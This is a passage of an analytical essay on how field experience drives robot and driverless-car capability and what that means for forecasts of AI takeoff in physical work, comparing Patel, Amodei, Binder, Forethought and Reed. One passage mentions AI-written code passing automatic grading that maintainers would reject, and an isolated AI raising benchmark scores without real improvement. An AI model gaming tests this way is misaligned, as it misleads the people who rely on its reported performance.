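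Trust also depends on capability. Many families wouldn't want a stranger looking around their kitchen through the robot, but this worry should fade as the robot needs less help. To remove every barrier to deployment while keeping the robot's software fixed, the experimenter would have to supply free operators and families who didn't mind them. Millions of homes would then have robots that still couldn't work alone. We could say these homes lacked robots before because the robots weren't capable enough or because there were no cheap operators, but the difference is only in wording.

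The company could still answer the narrower question of how many more families would rent a robot within a year if operators cost half as much, or if the robot needed help half as often. It could test either change in one city and leave the other cities unchanged.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

The same confusion appears in a public argument, mostly about office work, over why AI hasn't spread faster. Patel calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that an AI system as able as a person would be much easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies, and an employer who had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. Companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, so he thinks they would hurry to buy AI labour if it were equally good.

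Patel (2025) rejects the claim that the AI systems of mid-2025 would have transformed the economy more than the internet did even if progress had stopped. He says large companies held back because it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He was judging the systems of that time and expected later ones to do better.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed. He told Patel in a February 2026 interview that diffusion is "very real" and isn't only a matter of what the models can't do. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which individual developers and new companies adopt many months faster than a large food-sales business does. Such a business needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the purchase to the managers below them. He still expected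 AI to spread faster than any earlier technology.

Amodei and Patel both make reasonable comparisons, each local in Lewontin's sense, and they could both be right about what they compare. Amodei compares companies that can all buy the same product, so any difference he finds will come mainly from the companies. Patel compares people and AI systems that face the same employers, so any difference he finds will come mainly from the workers.

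Each comparison has a weakness. The food business may have old software that makes the assistant less useful there, in which case limited capability explains some of the delay. Amodei has a commercial reason to blame his customers' procedures rather than his product, though he did say that the models' poor computer skills were blocking some deployment.

Patel's case is weaker for physical and regulated work. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join the economy immediately if new technologies can't. But however skilled a foreign surgeon is, she usually has to pass exams, and often repeat years of supervised training, before she can operate in an American hospital. A foreign lorry driver needs a licence too, but unlike with a driverless lorry, the authorities know how to test him, and he can put out his own warning devices.

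Patel accepts that use can improve AI, and expects learning from experience to drive most of the progress after AI reaches human level. He imagines many copies of a system doing different jobs and bringing what they learn back to a shared model. He mostly rejects the idea that outside barriers explain much of the present shortfall. But the capability he thinks is missing, learning on the job, is the one that would make deployment valuable. Without it, deploying a system in another thousand offices teaches it little unless somebody builds a training process for each task.

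Patel illustrates this with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. He counts this as missing capability, because a person could simply learn the job. Brookings would probably count it as a problem of cost, like the bakery's, even if it agreed with Patel on every fact about the laboratory.

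Amodei accepts that outside barriers slow deployment, but he describes diffusion as "downstream" of capability and gives deployment a much smaller part in creating it. He thinks broad training, together with a model's ability to use what it has just read, may be enough for most purposes, though Anthropic is also working on continual learning. He does see one loop, in which AI improves through the labour it contributes to research, rather than, or as well as, through recordings of its use. He estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier, and expected the effect to grow.

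Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to accepting the first three steps of the argument. They write that product development and adoption form a feedback loop. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, completed its loop in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before. Narayanan summarizes this in his slides for the World Bank: "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation."

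They nevertheless distinguish the invention of general AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both of these from adoption. Researchers can measure methods with benchmarks, products with trials among professionals, and adoption with surveys. So they would reject the inference that the question is unanswerable because the stages influence each other. Their distinction also removes an ambiguity in "capability". A company may have a method that could in principle learn to load any dishwasher, but no trained robot that can do it reliably. Research alone can produce better methods, but the trained robot may need experience in homes.

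The dispute between Patel and Amodei about learning on the job is harder to settle. Amodei said that programmers rarely complain that Claude Code is new to their company, because it can learn what it needs from their existing code. Patel answered that most jobs have no such written record. Housework doesn't, since few families have written down where they keep the colander or which chair has a loose leg. A developer could test how much the missing record matters by placing robots in a hundred unfamiliar homes, letting them keep notes but not retraining them, and comparing their work in the first and eighth weeks.

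## What the loop implies for takeoff in physical domains

A robot that became much more reliable during eight weeks in an unfamiliar home would have learned something its developer hadn't managed to teach it beforehand. Forecasts of takeoff in physical work should account for how much of this learning is still to be done and how long it takes, but several recent ones don't.

### Physical experience in existing forecasts

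Most accounts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, predict that very fast progress in robotics will follow. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that none of them specifies what the AI would have to solve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could reach both milestones without being able to do physical work, so the model would have to be extended to predict when AI will do that work.

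Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that physical skill would follow from cognitive skill, because an AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would have the spatial reasoning, real-time control and continual learning needed to run a robot. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation does not include field experience. He treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which he calls "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

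Binder argues that control is what robots lack, citing the skilled work people have done through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people steering robots remotely packed phones much less reliably than the policy that had practised on 96 robots. Human intelligence wasn't enough to make those robots reliable, although a better remote-control system might have helped.

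In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a forecast from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from the same sort of jump in ability. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and ask how fast factories could build them. They mention that working robots would generate data for training better ones, but they expect this to matter only after many are in use, and mostly set it aside.

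In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capability depends partly on experience in the field. They expect each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps each organisation, to need its own loop of use and improvement, because so much practical knowledge is unwritten and companies may not want to share their data. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

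The research organisation Forethought takes a position in between. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a software explosion inside a data centre, followed by broad deployment in which AI becomes expert in thousands of fields by learning from data about each. In this account, AI still needs field experience, but developers could gather the data in a few months because AI would by then have invented a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.

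### The case that the loop slows takeoff

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI-policy organisation GovAI, doubts that an AI could learn most jobs from inside a data centre. He argues that people and machines get good at most things only by practising them. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Even an AI that learned more from each example would have no examples of the work to learn from.

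Reed doesn't think simulation can make up for missing real-world data, because AI researchers who have never seen a job done can't tell whether a simulated version of it rewards the right things. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic grading on a popular coding benchmark. An isolated AI could keep raising its scores on such tests without getting better at the work.

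Reed's argument applies unevenly to physical work. The lack of data is a serious problem because robots need records of touch, precise motion and contact with their surroundings, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes as expensive and slow to gather at scale. But physical tasks are often easier to simulate than his main examples, such as negotiating or running a company, because physical outcomes, like whether a plate breaks when it hits a tiled floor, don't depend on what people think. Simulators are weakest where success depends on what people want.

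Even with plenty of data to collect, it takes time to build the machines and to decide after each round whether the system is safe enough to use more widely. For example, a regulator might let a driverless fleet triple in size after each annual review. Under the failure formula used earlier, with an exponent α of 0.4, a tenfold cut in failures requires 316 times as much experience. If experience triples along with the fleet, reaching that amount takes a little over five years, however quickly the company could build cars.

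Forethought's argument about learning algorithms is the strongest reply. A network trained on chess is of little use for Go, but the same algorithm can learn either game. The design behind today's language models also works for images and sound. An algorithm discovered on virtual tasks would therefore probably work on physical ones too. A person can learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. If an algorithm learned as quickly and could combine experience from many cars, a hundred cars could give it that much practice in an hour.

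Reed answers that researchers can't tell which algorithms learn best on the job without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Forethought expects the AI to have some real tasks for checking its work. For handling objects, Forethought seems to have the stronger argument, because a company can fill a hall with robots and a few hundred kinds of household object without selling anything.

An AI system that learned a physical task quickly would still have to show that it had learned it. Based on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in Austin, a new driving system would need to travel about 920,000 miles without an injury crash before its developer could be 95% confident that it did better than human drivers. For a kind of accident a hundred times rarer, it would need 92 million miles. An examiner can pass a teenager after a short test because there are long records of how people who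 pass that test go on to drive, but a new learning algorithm has no such record. It could build one, and a regulator that had seen it succeed in ten fields might ask for less evidence in the eleventh.

### The case that the loop speeds takeoff

A person needs ten years to gain ten years of work experience, but 3,650 robots can collect that much in a day. Every robot can then run a policy trained on all of it. If AI learns physical work mainly through practice, this gives it a large advantage over people, who have to train each new worker separately.

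The best reply is that ten years of experience collected in one day cont0ain only that day's events. The robots wouldn't see the seasons change or a gripper wear out, and they couldn't learn how a family behaves after living with a robot for six months. The data would cover many kitchens but very little change within any of them. This matters more for jobs that vary a great deal from month to month, such as driving in a northern city, than for jobs that vary little, such as packing phones.

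Machines that share one policy also share its faults, so trouble with closed lanes in California could take Waymo's cars off freeways everywhere. If one lorry driver proves unreliable, the rest keep driving, so a human workforce rarely loses all its experience on a type of road at once. A company can reduce the risk of a shared fault by running several versions of its software, but then each improvement takes longer to reach every machine.

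The third argument for speed is that better machines attract more use, and the possible profits are very large. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working round the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour. Today's robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). But at a fifth of human speed, the same robot would still do $6 worth of work an hour and pay for itself in about 30 weeks.

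Failures can cancel out the slow robot's earnings. Suppose it does four jobs an hour, fails at 5% of them, and each failure costs $30 to fix. The failures then cost $6 an hour, which is all it earns.

| Share of jobs that fail | Earnings per hour after failures | Weeks to repay $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | never |
| 2.5% | $3.00 | 60 |
| 0.5% | $5.40 | 33 |
| 0 | $6.00 | 30 |

Cutting the failure rate from 5% to 2.5% turns a worthless machine into one that repays its price in just over a year, which might bring in a flood of orders. Cutting it from 0.5% to zero shortens the payback period by only three weeks. The loop can therefore be very strong near the starting threshold and weak soon afterwards, even if buyers respond only to money.

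The example also shows why the fast case is strongest for jobs where mistakes are cheap. If each failure cost $3 to fix, the robot would be worth buying while it still failed at 5% of its jobs, and it could learn to avoid those failures while customers paid for them. Warehouse work comes close to this. Rivière and Denain classed picking varied warehouse items as commercially deployed. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which does this work, asks a person for help when it can't handle an item.

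### What very capable AI researchers would change

Automated research on physical robots has already begun in a simple form. In issue 463 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that researchers with the chipmaker Nvidia built ENPIRE, software that puts physical robots through the kind of autonomous experiment cycle that AI agents already run on computers. He calls it "a crude self-improvement loop."

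Much better AI researchers could speed up several parts of the loop. They could write simulators that model friction and soft materials more accurately, and design policies that learn more from each hour of work. In practice halls, they could have models judge outcomes from camera images, replacing some of the people who label them, and program some of the robots to reset the scene for the others. They could also help make robots cheaper. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers already sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges, with basic models at about $1,600.

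Faster diagnosis would help too. AI researchers might have corrected Waymo's school-bus fault in five days instead of 56. But Waymo would still have had to wait for its cars to encounter school buses on the road to find out that violations continued after the correction. That wait would have started sooner, but it would not have been much shorter.

It is harder to see how AI researchers could get factories built faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes at least six to nine months in China and more than two years in most Western countries, assuming human engineers and workers. AI could plan the work better, and robots could eventually do some of it, but the first wave of robots has to come from factories that people build. AI researchers also can't make winter come sooner, get people used to a machine they have had for only a week, or decide for cyclists how much risk to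 accept from a fleet while it learns.

Forethought doesn't expect a shortage of data to stop AI from improving AI research, partly because AI companies have unfettered access to where that work happens. A company that makes household robots doesn't have that kind of access to people's kitchens. A failed experiment in a data centre also wastes only computing time, but physical AI has no reset button, Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios, and its makers have to live with the consequences.

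Forethought also argues that shortages of data would slow a software explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each step can still be shorter than the one before. This holds when the delay is proportional to the length of the step, but a fixed wait sets a minimum length for every step. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each step of research takes two-thirds as long as the previous one.

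| Step | Research alone (months) | Every step 50% longer | Six-month physical wait added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

By the eighth step, the version with proportional delays is still speeding up, while the one with a physical wait has nearly stopped speeding up. No amount of research would bring the latter's steps below six months. A developer could partly avoid this by starting on its next software version before the current one has finished its wait, as Waymo presumably does, but it would then be building on software it hadn't fully tested.

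Money could shorten some of the waits. Davidson, quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, expects developers to buy their way past the shortage: "The market economy will find a way." A rich developer could rent thousands of kitchens, or pay for test fleets on the scale that Alphabet funded for Waymo. Reed himself accepts that AI companies could recreate whole parts of the economy instead of deploying into it, though he thinks this would also take time and a lot of money.

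### One forecast worked in two ways

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI researchers will have done everything they can from inside a data centre by the end of 2030. Suppose also that the best household robot then still fails ten times as often as families will tolerate.

The first forecaster calls this the date of capability and adds a fixed five years for factories, rules and habits to catch up, so she expects widespread use at the end of 2035. The second expects the robot to improve only as it gains experience. By the same failure formula as before, the time until families will accept it is

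T = log R / (α × log g)

Here R is the factor by which the robot must reduce its failures, 10 in this case, and g is the factor by which total experience grows each year.

| α | Experience needed | Years if experience doubles yearly | Years if it triples | Years if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 11.1 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 8.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
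| 1 | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With α at 0.4, families would accept the robot in the middle of 2033 if experience grew tenfold each year, and in the spring of 2039 if it doubled each year. The fixed delay gives a date between the two, which is too late if the loop is fast and too early if it is slow. The second forecaster's dates also mark only the start of wide adoption, so she may need to add some of the first forecaster's delay after them.

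Raising the exponent α from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the time to reach the threshold by 40%, and going from doubling to tenfold growth in experience cuts it by 70%. The distance from the threshold can matter even more. With α at 0.4 and experience doubling every year, a robot that must halve its failures takes 2.5 years, while one that must cut them a hundredfold takes 16.6. So a forecaster who can investigate only one or two inputs should usually start with that distance and the growth of experience. The exponent matters as much as growth only if it might be close to 1.

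Tenfold growth would be hard to sustain, because a fleet's experience can't grow much faster than the fleet for long. Denain and Rivière describe a scenario where demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. Production would then grow roughly 2 to 3.7 times a year. If experience grew at the same rate and α were 0.4, a tenfold cut in failures would take between about four and a half and eight and a half years. It would take somewhat less time if each robot also worked longer hours or sent back better data.

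Someone also has to pay for the growth in deployment, because families won't rent a robot that fails ten times as often as they would accept. A forecaster who assumes that experience will double every year should be able to say who will fund the fourth doubling.

The two methods also differ in what would change the forecast date. If a government banned household robots in 2031 and 2032, the first forecaster might not move her date at all, because factories and regulators could use the two years to prepare. The second would delay hers by up to two years, depending on how much practice could continue without customers. If AI researchers found a way to halve failures without new experience, the second forecaster would bring her date forward by two and a half years if experience doubles every year, or by nine months if it grows tenfold every year.

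If the researchers could cut failures tenfold from inside the data centre, no gap would remain and the first forecaster's method would be better. Much of the disagreement between Binder, Forethought and Reed is about how much of R the researchers can remove this way. Binder's argument implies they can remove nearly all of it. Reed thinks they can't do so for most jobs, and Forethought expects them to leave a gap that a few months of data would close.

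### What to record for each domain

A forecaster should first find out whether the loop is closed, because a maker learns very little from even a million robots if they never send data back. She can then estimate what it costs to tell whether a job went well, how many hours of useful experience arrive each week, and how long a fix takes to reach the machines after an incident. She also needs to know how far the system is from its starting threshold and what limits building more machines.

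The table gives rough entries for three domains. It draws on the cases described earlier and on the two Epoch analyses.

| Quantity | Driverless taxis | Warehouse picking and sorting | Household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the loop closed? | Yes at Waymo | Yes at Ambi, unclear elsewhere | Mostly practice and pilots |
| Cost of detecting success | Low for crashes, high for violations nobody records | Low for a dropped item | High when it depends on the owner's wishes |
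| Experience per week | Over 4 million miles at Waymo | About 500,000 parcels at Ambi | Little from paying customers |
| Incident to fix | 32 to 182 days in four recalls | Not public | Not public |
| Distance from threshold | Past it in parts of many cities, not on freeways | Past it for simple picking | Short for laundry and tidying, long for cooking |
| Limit on building machines | Vehicles and sensors | Few at present | Precision gearboxes for humanoids |

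Useful hours are the easiest entry to inflate. Tesla's supervised miles passed 10 billion without the driverless release that Musk had led people to expect. A forecaster should therefore measure experience by how much it reduces failures rather than by the company's mileage count. For a robot, she might record how many different homes it has worked in as well as its hours. Rivière and Denain found that few demonstrations show a robot coping with objects or places it hadn't trained on, and they consider this the main obstacle to wider use.

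The distance to a target success rate depends on the absolute amount of experience required, as well as the multiple. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, and for most of those tasks the company had collected under nine hours of task-specific data. Raising the success rate to 90% means cutting failures from 48% to 10%. If α is 0.4, that takes about 50 times as much experience, or roughly 450 hours, which ten robots could collect in just over a week.

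By the same formula, cutting Waymo's remaining failures tenfold would require about 86 billion driverless miles. At its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than 400 years. If Waymo doubled its cumulative miles every year, it could get there in 8.3 years, but it would have to drive about 43 billion of those miles in the last year. At 50,000 miles per car that year, it would need some 860,000 cars, compared with the 3,067 covered by its school-bus recall.

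The robot's 450 hours may be far too few, because practising on one lock might not help it with another, and the formula was only a plausible example. But the contrast explains why new loops can progress so quickly. Multiplying a small amount of experience takes few additional hours, so a new robot skill's experience can grow fiftyfold before an established fleet has added a tenth to its own.

### Stalls and surges

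A forecaster can easily mistake a stall below the starting threshold for a permanent one. In the table of robots that fail at 5% of their jobs or less, sales would be zero at 5%. They would also be zero at 10% and 20%, so a forecaster who watched only sales would see no change as the robot's failure rate fell from 20% to 5%. One who tracked failure rates would see that the robot was getting close to the threshold.

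A stall can also end for reasons unrelated to the machines themselves. According to Denain and Rivière, production of robotic arms grew again in the 2010s after a long plateau because China was expanding its factories. A cheaper gripper, a developer willing to lose money or a method borrowed from another field could end a stall in household robots. Some stalls last, especially where failures are dangerous and nobody will pay for practice. A forecaster who calls a stall permanent should be able to explain why outside changes like these are unlikely to end it.

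The opposite mistake is to assume that a surge above the threshold will continue indefinitely. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière calculate that this trend would lead to about 75 million in 2031, but they distrust that projection because most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, and the machines can't yet do much useful work.

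The supply of reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would also soon limit the trend. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current output of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. That is only five doublings above the 2025 figure, or two and a half years at the recent pace. Suppliers will expand, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise their output to 10–30 times its current level by 2030. That would still support only 5–15 million humanoids a year, and fewer if makers choose hands with dozens of motors, which need many more reducers.
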